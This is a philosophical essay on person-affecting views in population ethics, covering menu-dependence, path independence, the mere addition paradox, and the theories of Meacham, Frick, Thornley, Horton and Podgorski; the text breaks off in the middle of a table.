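# Menu-dependence and intransitivity in person-affecting views of population ethics

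## Person-affecting views and how their verdicts can conflict

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy about choices that affect how many people will ever live, who they will be and how well their lives will go. A couple deciding whether to have a child faces such a choice. So does a government that sets taxes or builds safer roads, because these policies affect who is born later. Philosophers usually describe the options by giving each person a welfare level, a number for how good that person's life is for them. A life is worth living if its level is above zero and not worth living if its level is below zero.

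On a person-affecting view, other things equal, we are permitted but not required to create people who would have good lives. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the underlying thought in 1973 by saying that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy ...". This reasoning is common. Broome (2005) points out in *Should We Value Population?* that when economists value a road-safety scheme, they count the extra years for the people it saves but leave out the children and grandchildren those people go on to have. Yet many who share Narveson's thought also believe that human extinction would be very bad. In *Climate Change and Population Ethics*, Broome takes this conflict as a reason to examine the thought closely.

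Broome (1996), in *The Welfare Economics of Population*, sets out two of Narveson's arguments. The first is that one outcome is surely better than another only if it is better for someone, but a happy existence is not better for a person than never existing. If it were, never existing would be worse for that person, and a person who never exists has no level of wellbeing. The second is that if we owe our duty to promote wellbeing to the people whose wellbeing it is, we cannot owe anyone a duty to bring them into existence, because if we didn't, there would be no one we had failed.

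Few people extend this neutrality to miserable lives. A couple who could have a happy child and decide against it do nothing wrong, but a couple who know that a genetic defect would give any child of theirs a short life of pain would do wrong to conceive. The procreation asymmetry is the view that it is wrong to create a person with a bad life, but not wrong to decline to create a person with a good one. The asymmetry is hard to justify. Arrhenius (2009), in *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?*, notes that if the argument from non-existence shows that existing cannot be better for someone than never existing, it also shows that existing cannot be worse. The objection to creating the miserable child then needs some other basis.

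Many choices also determine which people will exist, but not how many. In an example that Arrhenius takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a woman has a medical condition that will pass in two months. If she conceives now, her child will have a handicap; if she waits, she will have a different child without one. It seems that she should wait, but this raises the non-identity problem: the child she would have now could not complain of being worse off, because that child would never have existed if she had waited.

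Person-affecting views disagree about choices between creating different people. Suppose someone must create either a person at welfare level 1 or a different person at level 100. A narrow view permits creating the person at 1, while a wide view requires creating the person at 100. The narrow verdict fits Narveson's arguments, since the person at 1 loses nothing by existing. The wide verdict is much easier to believe, but its defenders must justify it without appealing to anyone's complaint.

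### Better outcomes and permissible choices

Claims about goodness are easily confused with claims about permissibility. Claims about goodness rank outcomes, such as a world with an extra person and the same world without them, as better, worse or equally good, while claims about permissibility are about what an agent may do. Someone can think that one more happy child would make the world better and still think that a couple may decline to have it.

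Philosophers dispute how closely permissibility and goodness are connected. In 1996 Broome argued from permissibility to goodness. He held that it is surely wrong, other things equal, to make the world less good than it could have been. Since the childless couple do nothing wrong, he concluded that having the child would not have made the world better. By 2005 Broome called the connection contentious and confined the argument to goodness alone.

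The distinction matters because "better than" is transitive, meaning that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z. "Equally as good as" is also transitive. It is much less clear that anything similar holds for what one may choose.

### The child who could be better off

A couple can have no child, have a child at welfare level 5, or have the same child at level 10. Their choice affects only the child's welfare. Broome discusses this case with levels 1 and 2, but the exact numbers don't matter.

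Suppose neutrality about creating people means that adding a person with a good life leaves the world exactly as good as it was. Then having the child at welfare level 5 and having the child at level 10 are each exactly as good as having no child. By transitivity, they are as good as each other. But having the child at 10 is better, because the same people exist either way, the child is far better off, and nobody is worse off.

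Because the argument doesn't depend on the particular welfare levels, Broome concludes that there can be at most one level at which adding a person leaves the world equally good. This is very different from what Narveson's slogan suggests. Adding a person above that neutral level would make the world better and would be worth some sacrifice from people who already exist. If the neutral level is well above zero, adding a person with a modestly good life would make the world worse, and preventing that life would be worth a sacrifice.

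### Three ways out

A defender of neutrality can deny that "neither better nor worse" means "equally good", because some pairs of options seem to be incomparable. Broome uses Sartre's example of a student who must either stay in France with a mother who needs him or leave to fight for the Free French. Neither choice is better, but they are not exactly equal. If having no child is incomparable both with having the child at 5 and with having the child at 10, the derivation fails, because being neither better nor worse is not transitive. The child at 10 can then be better than the child at 5 without contradiction.

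Broome objects that this sort of neutrality is "greedy". Creating a person is supposed to be neutral, yet it can cancel a loss to someone who already exists, so that the loss and the creation together are not worse than neither, even though a bad thing plus a neutral thing should be bad. Broome finds it absurd that, because most large policies change who will be born, outcomes with and without global warming would probably be incomparable too, despite the deaths and other harms it causes.

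Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the intuition of neutrality*, defends incomparability, arguing that greediness is not an unacceptable feature of it. Rabinowicz also explains that the incomparability arises because different preference orderings over the outcomes are permissible. This partly answers Broome's earlier complaint that escaping transitivity by calling two options "not ranked" looks like cheating until somebody says what the phrase means.

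A more drastic option is to give up transitivity. One could then accept both equalities and still hold that the child at 10 is better than the child at 5. Broome rules this out from the start as a violation of the logic of "better than". The philosopher Larry Temkin disagrees, arguing in *Rethinking the Good* that transitivity is not true simply in virtue of what "better than" means, according to the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Temkin stops short of recommending that we drop transitivity, but argues that we will have to give up something that now seems obvious, and that transitivity is a candidate. Temkin's case rests partly on a person-affecting principle. Ross (2015), in *Rethinking the person-affecting principle*, replies that Temkin's formulations of that principle all face serious problems, and proposes a substitute meant to keep their spirit.

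The remaining way out is to talk about permissibility and let the verdict depend on the menu, meaning the set of options open to the agent. This is close to what most people would say about the couple. If all three options are open, they may have the child at 10 or no child, but they should not have the child at 5. If the child at 10 is not available, they may have the child at 5 or no child. Adding the child at 10 to the menu therefore makes it wrong to have the child at 5. A view is menu-dependent when its verdict on two options can change because a third is added or removed. A natural explanation for the change is that a child at 5 has a grievance if they could have been at 10, but not if the only alternative was that they never existed. Johann Frick defends a view of this kind, as does Meacham in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*.

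The economist Partha Dasgupta's procedure, as Broome applies it, gives these verdicts in two steps. First, we compare the options that contain the same people and keep only the one that is best for them, so the child at 10 eliminates the child at 5. Then the people who already exist compare the remaining options, giving no weight to anyone who does not yet exist. The couple are equally well off with and without the child, so they may choose either. If the child at 10 is not an option, the child at 5 survives the first step. Broome thinks the answers are right for this case but doubts the justification. He objects that Dasgupta treats a possible child like an outsider to a community, with a weaker claim than its members have, whereas a child who may never exist has no claim to be created.

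This instance of menu-dependence is quite orderly, though menu-dependence can sound like inconsistency. Stewart, in *Path Independence and a Persistent Paradox of Population Ethics*, shows that a similar choice satisfies path independence, the requirement that what one may choose from a menu does not depend on the order in which one considers its parts. The couple could first compare having no child with having the child at 5, keep both options, and then add the child at 10, which rules out the child at 5. Or they could first compare the two versions of the child's life, keep the better one, and then compare it with having no child. Either way, they may have no child or have the child at 10.

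The child case cannot distinguish menu-dependence from incomparability, so a harder case is needed. Suppose that having no child is incomparable with having the child in either version of its life, and that one may choose any option that is not worse than another on the menu. These assumptions yield exactly the permissions just described.

### Ann, Ben and Cal

Neutrality about creating people suggests a simple rule that compares two outcomes only by how things go for the people who exist in both. Suppose there are three possible people, all of whom would have lives worth living, and three outcomes, each containing two of them.

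| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 | does not exist |
| Y | does not exist | 1 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | does not exist | 1 |

Only Ben exists in both X and Y, and he has 2 in X and 1 in Y, so X beats Y. Only Cal exists in both Y and Z, and Cal does better in Y, so Y beats Z. Only Ann exists in both Z and X, and Ann does better in Z, so Z beats X. The ranking is a cycle, so whichever outcome one picks, another beats it.

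Arrhenius presents a case with the same structure, using groups of people with totals of 10 and 5, and credits a similar example to a 1987 article by Temkin. The result is odd because the three outcomes each contain one person at 1 and one at 2, and differ only in who those people are. Arrhenius thinks the intuitively correct answer is that the outcomes are equally good.

Moving from goodness to permissibility does not by itself solve the problem. Suppose it is wrong to choose an outcome if another on the menu is better for someone and worse for no one, where people who exist in only one of the two count as neither better nor worse off. Then X is wrong because Z is available, Y is wrong because X is available, and Z is wrong because Y is available. The agent cannot avoid acting wrongly, even if everyone involved would have a wonderful life. Arrhenius then adds a fourth outcome containing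 only new people whose lives are barely worth living. None of them could be better off in any alternative, so there is no person-affecting objection to creating them. Every other option is wrong, so the agent must choose this outcome.

A defender of incomparability might say that X, Y and Z are not ranked, because each comparison involves somebody who exists on only one side. As a general rule, this would exclude far too many comparisons. Arrhenius asks us to compare a world in which a vast number of people suffer horribly with one in which the same people all have excellent lives and one extra happy person exists. The rule would make these two worlds incomparable because of the extra person. Arrhenius (2003), in *The Person-Affecting Restriction, Comparativism, and the Moral Status of Potential People*, also objects that people have to choose in practice, for example in medicine, and being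 told that the options are incomparable does not help them.

Menu-dependence does better, but it lets the verdict on two options change when a third is removed. Arrhenius considers adding up everyone's welfare and then subtracting an amount for each person who is worse off than they could have been. If that amount is the size of the shortfall, X scores 3 minus 1, or 2, because Ann has 1 and could have had 2. Y and Z also score 2, so the agent may choose any of the three. If Z is removed, Ann exists only in X and has no shortfall, so X scores 3. Y still scores 2 because Ben could have had more. The agent must now choose X, although Y was permissible when Z was available.

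This is a more radical kind of menu-dependence than the child case needs, because it breaks path independence. The agent's final choice depends on the order of comparison: an agent who first compares X with Y keeps X and then gives it up for Z, while one who first compares Y with Z keeps Y and then gives it up for X. As Stewart explains, path independence implies that an option permissible in a large menu stays permissible when other options are removed. Each of X, Y and Z loses to one of the others when only those two are available, so under path independence none of them could be permissible when all three are available. Any view that keeps the three pairwise verdicts and still lets the agent choose something therefore violates path independence, whether or not it uses the scoring method.

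## Adding people to a population: Meacham's harm-minimizing view

Meacham's harm-minimizing view counts only people's shortfalls, whereas Arrhenius's scoring method subtracts them from total welfare. A person's peak is the highest welfare they have in any outcome the agent could bring about, with non-existence counting as zero. The harm to a person who exists in an outcome is their peak minus their welfare there. The harm an option does is the sum of the harms to everyone who exists in its outcome. An option is permissible if and only if no other option does less harm.

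Suppose an agent can leave two people at 10 each, or raise one of them to 15 while the other drops to 0. Leaving both at 10 does 5 units of harm, because one could have had 15. The alternative does 10 units, because the other could have had 10. The agent must therefore leave both at 10.

Counting non-existence as zero produces the procreation asymmetry. Suppose the agent can create nobody, or create two people, one at 5 and one at −5. The person at 5 is as well off as they can be, but the person at −5 is 5 worse off than if they had never existed, so creating the pair does 5 units of harm. Creating nobody does no harm, because only people who exist in an outcome add to its harm. The agent must therefore create nobody, even if the happy person would be at 500. Some critics think creating the pair should be permissible, and even obligatory if the happy life is good enough. Meacham doesn't share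 their intuition, but has no strong feelings about the case.

### Matching people across outcomes

The rule requires a way to identify the same person across outcomes. With ordinary identity, it is a narrow view. If the choice is between a person with welfare 1 and a different person with welfare 100, each has the highest welfare available to them, so neither option does any harm and both are permissible.

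Meacham finds this sort of verdict unacceptable and illustrates why with another of Parfit's examples. A 14-year-old girl can have a child now, at level 5, or wait until she is 21 and have a different child, at level 10. We instinctively object to her having the child now because she could give her child a better start in life by waiting, as if the same child would exist either way.

Meacham takes this instinct seriously and draws on the philosopher David Lewis's counterpart theory. On this theory, Bob could have been a plumber if some other possible world contains a plumber who resembles Bob in the relevant respects. Which respects are relevant depends on the context, but we don't want the wrongness of the girl's choice to depend on how we happen to be talking about it. Meacham therefore proposes a fixed way of matching people for moral purposes. For each ordered pair of outcomes, a saturating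 counterpart relation matches people in the first outcome with people in the second under four conditions:

1. Each person has at most one counterpart, and no two people share one.
2. Anyone who already exists at the time of the choice has a counterpart whose life and circumstances were exactly the same up to that time.
3. As many people as possible have counterparts.
4. No other matching that meets the first three conditions gives the first outcome less harm.

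The girl already exists, so her counterpart is herself. That leaves one child in each outcome, and the third condition makes them counterparts. The child at 5 then has a peak of 10, so having a child now does 5 units of harm and waiting does none. In the same way, creating the person at 1 instead of the person at 100 does 99 units of harm. This makes the view a wide one, and Thornley (2024) classifies it as wide in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*.

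The fourth condition matters when the outcomes contain different numbers of people. Suppose the options are to create one person at 10, or two people at 10 and 5. Only one of the two can be the single person's counterpart. If that were the person at 5, creating the pair would do 5 units of harm. Under the fourth condition, it is the person at 10, so creating the pair does no harm and both options are permissible.

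Saturating counterparts also help with what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better even though its members have lives barely worth living. Meacham considers a choice between ten people at 100 and a much larger number of different people at 1. With ordinary identity, neither option does harm, so we may choose the larger population. With saturating counterparts, ten of the people at 1 fall short by 99 each. Choosing the larger population therefore does 990 units of harm, however many others it contains, so we must choose the ten people at 100.

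One natural explanation for menu-dependence, that a child who could have been better off has a grievance, doesn't easily extend to these verdicts. Because of the non-identity problem, a child the girl has now would have no such grievance in the ordinary sense. Meacham concedes that someone might call the result merely "person-affecting-ish", but replies that we should judge the harm rule and the matching rule as a package, partly by how plausible their joint verdicts are. This is a reasonable way to assess a theory, but it means that much of the support for the matching rule comes from the verdicts, so the rule can't do much to explain them.

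### The mere addition paradox

Meacham's view gives especially good verdicts in a case that has troubled population ethics since the 1980s. In *Acts and Outcomes*, Parfit (1996) begins with a large population in which everyone has a high quality of life. He claims that most of us would believe a population twice as large, with everyone worse off, would be worse. We would also mostly believe that merely adding an extra group to the original population would not make things worse, provided the extra people's lives were well worth living, even if less good than everyone else's.

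A problem arises when we compare the unequal population with an equal one of the same size. In Meacham's version, W1 contains ten people at welfare level 10, W2 contains ten people at 10 and another ten at 5, and W3 contains twenty people at 9. It seems permissible to choose W2 over W1, since W2 only adds people with good lives. It seems we must choose W3 over W2, since W3 has the same number of people, no inequality and a higher average. But W1 seems better than W3, and with more extreme numbers, choosing W3 over W1 would amount to accepting the repugnant conclusion.

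The harm-minimizing view with saturating counterparts agrees with all three judgments, assuming that none of these people exists yet.

| Menu | Harm of W1 | Harm of W2 | Harm of W3 | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 and W2 | 0 | 0 | not available | W1, W2 |
| W2 and W3 | not available | 40 | 10 | W3 |
| W1 and W3 | 0 | not available | 10 | W1 |
| All three | 0 | 40 | 10 | W1 |

When only W1 and W2 are available, the ten people at 10 in W2 are the counterparts of the people in W1, and the ten at 5 have no counterparts, so everyone is at their peak. If W3 is also available, the people at 5 have counterparts at 9. Each falls short by 4, so W2 contains 40 units of harm. Ten of the people in W3 have counterparts at 10 in the other outcomes. Each falls short by 1, so W3 contains 10 units of harm.

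These verdicts violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that how two options compare shouldn't depend on what else is on the menu. Meacham states the principle for permissibility in two parts. First, if two options are both permissible on some menu, they are either both permissible or both wrong on any menu containing both. Second, if one option is permissible and another is wrong on some menu, the second option is wrong on every menu containing both.

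When all three outcomes are available, the principle implies that each of them is wrong. W2 is wrong because it is wrong when only W2 and W3 are available. W1 is then wrong too, because W1 and W2 are both permissible when they are the only options. W3 is wrong because it is wrong when only W1 and W3 are available. Meacham also proves that the contradiction remains if we instead say that we must choose W2 over W1, say that we may choose either W1 or W3, or make both changes. As long as every menu has a permissible option, any theory that keeps the three judgments must reject the principle.

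Meacham therefore counts the violation as a strength of the view. The proof is correct, but someone more confident in the principle than in the three judgments could equally conclude from it that one of the judgments is mistaken.

According to Meacham, no relation of being better all things considered can be directly tied to what we ought to do, independent of the menu, and transitive all at once. Stewart cites a 1987 article by Temkin as advocating that we relax the transitivity of "better than". Meacham can keep transitivity for the ranking on any given menu, since ranking outcomes by harm is transitive, but the ranking changes when the menu does.

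One could also deny that the view violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Roberts (2003), in *Is the Person-Affecting Intuition Paradoxical?*, defends person-affecting views against charges of inconsistency from Broome and Temkin. Meacham takes from that article the point that a full description of W2 would include the fact that the agent could have chosen W3. If so, W2 with W3 available and W2 without it are different outcomes, so no outcome ever appears on two menus and nothing could violate the principle. Meacham grants that this would make the principle empty, so he defends the view using the coarser descriptions. Roberts (2017), in *Is a person-affecting solution to the nonidentity problem impossible?*, defends menu-dependence more directly, arguing against two objections to the idea that whether one outcome is worse than another can depend on a third.

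### The two parts of path independence

The independence of irrelevant alternatives is a demanding principle. It rules out even the orderly verdicts about the child who could be better off, so violating it may not be much of a cost. Stewart asks whether we could keep the three judgments if we required only path independence, which is weaker. Path independence is equivalent to the combination of two conditions:

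- Property α: if an option is permissible, it stays permissible when we remove other options from the menu.
- Aizerman's axiom: if we remove only options that are wrong, nothing that was wrong becomes permissible.

Aizerman's axiom means that losers cannot dislodge winners: adding an option that is itself wrong to choose cannot make a previously permissible option wrong.

The child case satisfies both conditions. Aizerman's axiom allows the child at 5 to become permissible when we remove the child at 10, because that option is not wrong.

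With ordinary identity, the harm-minimizing view has the same implications for the Ann, Ben and Cal cycle as Arrhenius's scoring method. When all three outcomes are available, each involves 1 unit of harm, so all are permissible. But removing Y makes X wrong, which violates Property α.

Saturating counterparts remove this cycle. Each outcome contains one person at level 1 and one at level 2, and the fourth condition pairs people at the same level. Nobody falls short on any menu, so X, Y and Z are always permissible. This fits Arrhenius's judgment that the three outcomes are equally good.

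They do not restore path independence in mere addition. W3 is wrong on the full menu, yet removing it makes W2 permissible, contrary to Aizerman's axiom. An agent who first compares W2 with W3 keeps W3, then compares it with W1 and must choose W1. If the agent instead starts with W1 and W3, she keeps W1, then compares it with W2 and may choose either. Somebody who controlled the order of comparison could therefore determine whether W2 was permissible without changing the available outcomes.

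### Stewart's theorem

No other theory can avoid this problem while keeping the three judgments. Stewart proves that path independence and two ethical premises together imply a version of the repugnant conclusion. The first premise, Mere Addition, is that it is permissible to add people with good lives to a population of people with good lives when the only alternative is not to add them. The second, Non-Anti-Egalitarianism, is that it is wrong to choose an unequal population over a perfectly equal one that is the same size and has higher total welfare.

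To see how the proof works, let A be ten people at 100. Let A+ be the same population with 10,000 people at 1 added, for a total of 11,000. Let E be 10,010 people at 1.1, for a total of 11,011. The argument then runs as follows:

1. By Mere Addition, A+ is permissible when only A and A+ are available.
2. By Non-Anti-Egalitarianism, A+ is wrong when only A+ and E are available.
3. On the menu of all three, A+ must therefore be wrong. If it were permissible, Property α would make it permissible when we removed A, which contradicts step 2.
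4. A cannot be the only permissible option of the three. If it were, E would be wrong, and by Aizerman's axiom removing E could not make A+ permissible, which contradicts step 1.
5. Something must be permissible, so E is.
6. By Property α, E is still permissible when only A and E are available.

We may therefore choose 10,010 people with lives barely worth living over ten people with wonderful lives, and the same argument works for any starting population, however large and well off. This conclusion is weaker than Parfit's, because it doesn't imply that the larger population is better or that we must choose it. But many people who reject Parfit's version would reject this one too.

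Path independence can also be stated in terms of rankings, which shows how transitivity is involved. A view satisfies path independence exactly when some set of complete, transitive rankings meets this condition: an option is permissible if and only if it comes first, or ties for first, on at least one of them. Two rankings are enough for the child case. One ranks the child at 10 first, the child at 5 second and no child last. The other ranks no child first, then the child at 10, then the child at 5. No such set exists for mere addition. At least one ranking must put A+ at least as high as A, and every ranking must put E above A+. By transitivity, that first ranking must put E above A, which makes E permissible when only A and E are available.

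The harm-minimizing view accepts both ethical premises. When two outcomes contain the same number of people, none of whom exist yet and all of whom would have good lives, the outcome with the higher total well-being always does less harm. For example, W3 has a total of 180 and W2 has a total of 150, and W3 does 30 fewer units of harm. Since the view also rejects the repugnant conclusion, it cannot be path independent.

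### When a wrong option rules out a permissible one

Besides mere addition, the view violates Aizerman's axiom in a case that Meacham calls Asymmetric Creation. The agent can create nobody, two people at 5 and 10, or two people at 6 and 9. The counterparts of the people at 5 and 10 are the people at 6 and 9 respectively. The person at 5 could have had 6, and the person at 9 could have had 10, so creating either pair does 1 unit of harm. The agent must therefore create nobody, even though all four possible lives are good and either pair would be permissible if the other were not available.

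Meacham agrees that this looks odd, but suspects that we are tacitly relying on the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Each pair is permissible to create when the only alternative is to create nobody, so we infer that both should remain permissible when all three options are available. To show that this reasoning is unreliable, Meacham changes the second pair's welfare levels to 10 and 20. Creating the pair at 5 and 10 now does 15 units of harm and creating the better-off pair does none, so the agent may create the better-off pair or nobody. This seems right, although it also violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

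Stewart's axioms distinguish these cases, which weakens the comparison. With the pair at 10 and 20, the option that makes the worse-off pair wrong is permissible, as in the child case, and the verdicts are path independent. In Asymmetric Creation, each pair makes the other wrong although neither is permissible, so the agent can't answer the complaint against one pair by choosing the other. We can therefore accept the verdict about the pair at 10 and 20 and still object to the one in Asymmetric Creation.

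### Objections to path independence

A defender of the three judgments might still reject path independence. An egalitarian could argue that A+ is unjust when E is available, because the worse-off people could have had an equal share, and that this injustice rules out A+ even when E is wrong for some other reason. Frick defends this pattern of choices, and the harm-minimizing view also gives it.

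Stewart considers two ways to make the egalitarian's idea precise and finds the same weakness in both. One is to use a separate transitive ranking for each menu. Without some principle connecting the rankings, this rules out nothing, because we can reproduce any choices by ranking the permissible options on each menu above the others. The other is to treat A+ as a different option when E is also available. Path independence then does not apply to the case, but only because A+ no longer counts as the same option on both menus, which is also the difficulty with Roberts's fully detailed outcomes. The complaint about separate rankings applies less to the harm-minimizing view, which ranks the options on every menu by one formula and so rules out many patterns of choice, but the results may not be acceptable.

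According to Stewart, Frick's view implies that an agent who knows that A, A+ and E will all be available at some point should choose as if all three were available now. Such an agent would reject A+ even when the immediate choice is only between A and A+. This restores path independence but gives up Mere Addition.

If we do give up Aizerman's axiom, we can replace it with a weaker condition that Stewart suggests, Weak γ: if an option is the only permissible one on one menu and is permissible on another, it is permissible when we combine the two menus. Weak γ and Property α together still allow the three judgments about mere addition. W1 is the only permissible option beside W3 and is permissible beside W2, so it must be permissible when all three are available, as it is on the harm-minimizing view. With this change, the rankings in the set must still be free of cycles but no longer have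 to be transitive. Stewart doubts that this will attract many defenders of transitivity. Anyone who thinks that we should choose whatever comes top on a single transitive ranking already accepts path independence, which is a weaker requirement. But Meacham denies that any such ranking determines what we ought to do, so this argument has much less force against the harm-minimizing view.

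## Creating one child or another: Frick's defence and Thornley's dilemma

Meacham defends the harm-minimizing view mainly by appeal to its verdicts. Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, starts with an account of why a person's welfare gives us reasons at all. He models these reasons on the ones that promises give us. We have a reason not to make a promise that we will break, but we have no reason to make a promise just because we would keep it. We have a reason to keep a promise only if there is somebody we made it to. Frick argues that our reasons to give people welfare are likewise conditional on their existence.

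Frick argues that a person's happiness matters because the person matters. A person matters because of certain properties, such as the ability to choose ends, and someone who never exists has no properties. So if we don't create a person who would have been happy, there is nobody whose lack of happiness should concern us. But if we had had a reason to create that person, failing to act on it would be morally concerning, so Frick concludes that we had no such reason.

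Frick still has to explain why it is wrong to create a miserable child. If the reason arose only once the child existed, it could not count against conceiving. Frick therefore puts the condition inside the reason: a couple have a reason to make it true that, if they create a child, the child's life is worth living. They can comply by having no child or by giving a child a good life, so this gives them no reason to have a happy child rather than none. If a genetic defect makes a good life impossible, they have a reason not to conceive. If the child already exists, they have a reason to make its life worth living. Similarly, a climber without a working oxygen mask has a reason to stay off Everest, but having a working mask is no reason to climb it.

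To handle choices between children, Frick adds contrastive reasons, which are reasons to do one thing rather than another. If a couple are going to have a child, they have a reason to have that child at welfare level 10 rather than 5. They also have a reason to have a child at 10 rather than a different child at 5, which makes Frick's view a wide one. Neither is a reason to have a child in the first place. Frick accepts that the child at 5 would not have been wronged, so the second reason needs a different justification. Frick argues that we have reason to want the life of anyone we create to go as well as possible in absolute terms, even if it could not have gone better for them. Creating the better-off child brings the world closer to what we have reason to want.

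On this account, we should expect menu-dependence. The reason to have a child at welfare level 10 rather than one at level 5 applies only when both are possible. Adding the option of having the better-off child can therefore make it wrong to have the other, while having no child remains permissible.

Frick extends the account from reasons to the goodness of outcomes. Frick thinks that if one outcome is better than another, we must have some reason to choose it, so creating a happy child can't make the world better if we have no reason to do it. Yet Frick also holds that the world goes better if we create the child at welfare level 10 rather than 5. This is close to the combination that Broome used against neutrality. Frick responds with a theory on which the comparison between two outcomes depends on our reasons for bringing about one rather than the other under certain conditions. The theory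 gives Frick grounds to reject a version of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and rejecting it gives Frick a solution to the mere addition paradox.

### Does the account explain the asymmetry?

Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, consider Frick's account more plausible than its predecessors. But they argue that it explains the asymmetry only by appealing to a further, unexplained asymmetry that in effect restates the original, and that the conditional form of the reason doesn't help.

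Frick's account is certainly asymmetric, since it holds that the badness of a life gives us a reason against creating it, while the goodness of a life gives us no reason in favour. Frick acknowledges this and says that relying on the asymmetry directly would beg the question. The argument from non-existence is supposed to supply independent support.

But one could run a similar argument about misery. If we don't create a person who would have been miserable, there is nobody whose freedom from misery we should be glad about. Our reason not to create that person must come from how bad their life would be if they existed. It is then unclear why the goodness of a happy person's life couldn't likewise give us a reason to create them.

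Frick's best available answer is that the two failures differ. If we ignore the reason against creating a miserable person, somebody ends up with a bad life, whereas if we ignore a supposed reason to create a happy person, there is nobody for whom things went badly. This difference is real, but it settles the matter only if ignoring a reason to promote welfare must always leave someone whose situation we can regret. People who think happy lives are worth creating will deny that, and Frick doesn't claim to have a conclusive argument against them. The comparison with promises shows that the asymmetry is less peculiar than it looks, which is useful to those who already accept it but gives others little reason to change their minds.

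### Expanded Non-Identity

A theory can avoid Frick's contrastive reasons by accepting the narrow verdict that one may create a person at welfare level 1 instead of a different person at level 100. In *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views*, Elliott Thornley (EJT 2024) argues that this verdict causes problems once we add a third option.

| Option | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| Amy alone | 1 | does not exist |
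| Bobby alone | does not exist | 100 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

If at least one option is permissible on the full menu, a narrow view must imply one of three verdicts, each with a drawback.

If the agent may still create Amy alone, it is hard to see what could justify leaving her at 1, since creating both is better for her, gives Bobby a good life and leaves the two equally well off. If the agent may create both, she may lower Bobby from 100 to 10 to add one mediocre life, and that verdict becomes harder to accept as we raise the level Bobby could have had.

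If neither of these is permissible, the agent must create Bobby alone. Losers can then dislodge winners, because adding the option of creating both makes it wrong to create Amy alone, even though creating both is itself wrong. The harm-minimizing view, which is narrow if we use ordinary identity, implies that the agent must create Bobby alone. When all three options are available, Amy's peak welfare is 10 and Bobby's is 100. Creating Amy alone does 9 units of harm, creating Bobby alone does none, and creating both does 90.

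Thornley compares this with a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who is offered apple or blueberry pie and orders apple. When the waiter returns to say that there is also cherry, Morgenbesser switches to blueberry.

In the comments on EJT's post, Michael St Jules replies that the story is misleading. Morgenbesser's switch seems odd because we can't think of a reason for it, he argues, but a narrow view gives a reason in the case of Amy and Bobby. He adds that it isn't strange to change one's mind after learning which options are available. This fairly answers the charge that the pattern is arbitrary, but the reason is still peculiar. Amy's complaint is that she could have been at 10, yet giving her that life would have been wrong, and respecting her complaint means that she never exists.

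### Theories based on complaints

Two recent theories are meant to do better by distinguishing reasonable complaints from unreasonable ones. Thornley argues in *The Procreation Asymmetry, Improvable-Life Avoidance, and Impairable-Life Acceptance* that both have serious problems.

Joe Horton's theory allows the agent to create Amy alone. On this theory, a person can reasonably object to an act only if some alternative would have been better for them and, roughly, nobody could reasonably object to that alternative. The alternative must also do better on certain comparisons of total welfare. Bobby can reasonably object to the creation of both people at 10, because he could have had 100. Creating both was the only way to make Amy better off, so she has no reasonable objection to being created alone at 1.

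Thornley points out that the same reasoning applies if both people would be at 49. The agent may create Amy at 1 but may not create Amy and Bobby at 49, although the second option is far better for Amy and gives Bobby a life as good as hers. Horton defends a milder verdict of this kind by attacking a principle that might explain why we resist it, which is that an act must be permissible if it is better for some people than a permissible act and worse for no one. This principle fails if existing can be better for a child than never existing, because having no child is permissible but having a child at a lower level is wrong when that child could have been better off. Thornley replies that we can give up the principle and still find the verdict about Amy and Bobby implausible.

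Abelard Podgorski, who formulated the condition that losers can't dislodge winners, treats the decision as a tournament in which options compete two at a time. A person who exists in both options has a complaint against the one that is worse for them, and its strength equals the difference in their welfare. A person who exists in only one option has a complaint against it if their life there is bad. If their life there is good, their welfare offsets other people's complaints against that option. One option defeats another if the remaining complaints against it are weaker than those against the other.

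Forbidding every defeated option would be too strict, because defeats can form cycles. Podgorski instead forbids an option only if another option covers it. Option A covers option B if A defeats B and everything that B defeats.

Applied to Expanded Non-Identity, these rules give the following results:

- Creating both defeats creating Amy alone, because nothing answers Amy's complaint of 9.
- Creating Bobby alone defeats creating both. Bobby's complaint is 90, and Amy's welfare answers only 10 of it.
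- Neither Amy alone nor Bobby alone defeats the other, because nobody exists in both.

Creating both covers creating Amy alone, which defeats nothing. But creating Bobby alone does not cover creating both, because only creating both defeats creating Amy alone. The agent may therefore create Bobby alone or create both. Creating both, the option that makes it wrong to create Amy alone, is itself permissible, so no impermissible option has ruled out an otherwise permissible one.

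The drawback is that the agent may create two mediocre lives instead of one wonderful life, but only because creating Amy alone is also possible. If we remove that option, which is wrong to choose anyway, creating Bobby alone covers creating both, so creating both becomes wrong. This violates Property α, the condition that a permissible option stays permissible when we remove others.

Thornley's own objection to Podgorski uses a more troubling case of the same kind. Suppose the agent can create Amy at 100, or create Amy at 0 and Bobby at 2. Amy has a complaint of 100 against the second option and Bobby's welfare offsets only 2 of it, so the agent must choose the first. Now suppose the agent could also create Bobby alone at 1. The second option defeats this new option, because Bobby would be slightly worse off alone. The first option doesn't defeat the new one, because the two have nobody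 in common. The first option therefore no longer covers the second, and the agent may deprive Amy of a wonderful life merely because Bobby's life could have been slightly worse.

### A limit on harm-based theories

A better account of complaints may not avoid these problems. In *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, Campbell (2026) proves that every theory in a broad class has some serious drawback. The class contains the theories that permit an option if it makes nobody worse off than an alternative would and gives nobody a bad life they could have avoided by not existing. Campbell includes Horton's and Podgorski's theories in this class. Wide theories can also belong to it, because the proof doesn't involve a choice between creating different people.

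Campbell's example involves Ella, who exists whatever the agent does, and a large number of other people who may or may not exist.

| Option | Ella | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| A | −9 | do not exist |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | −10 | 1,000 |

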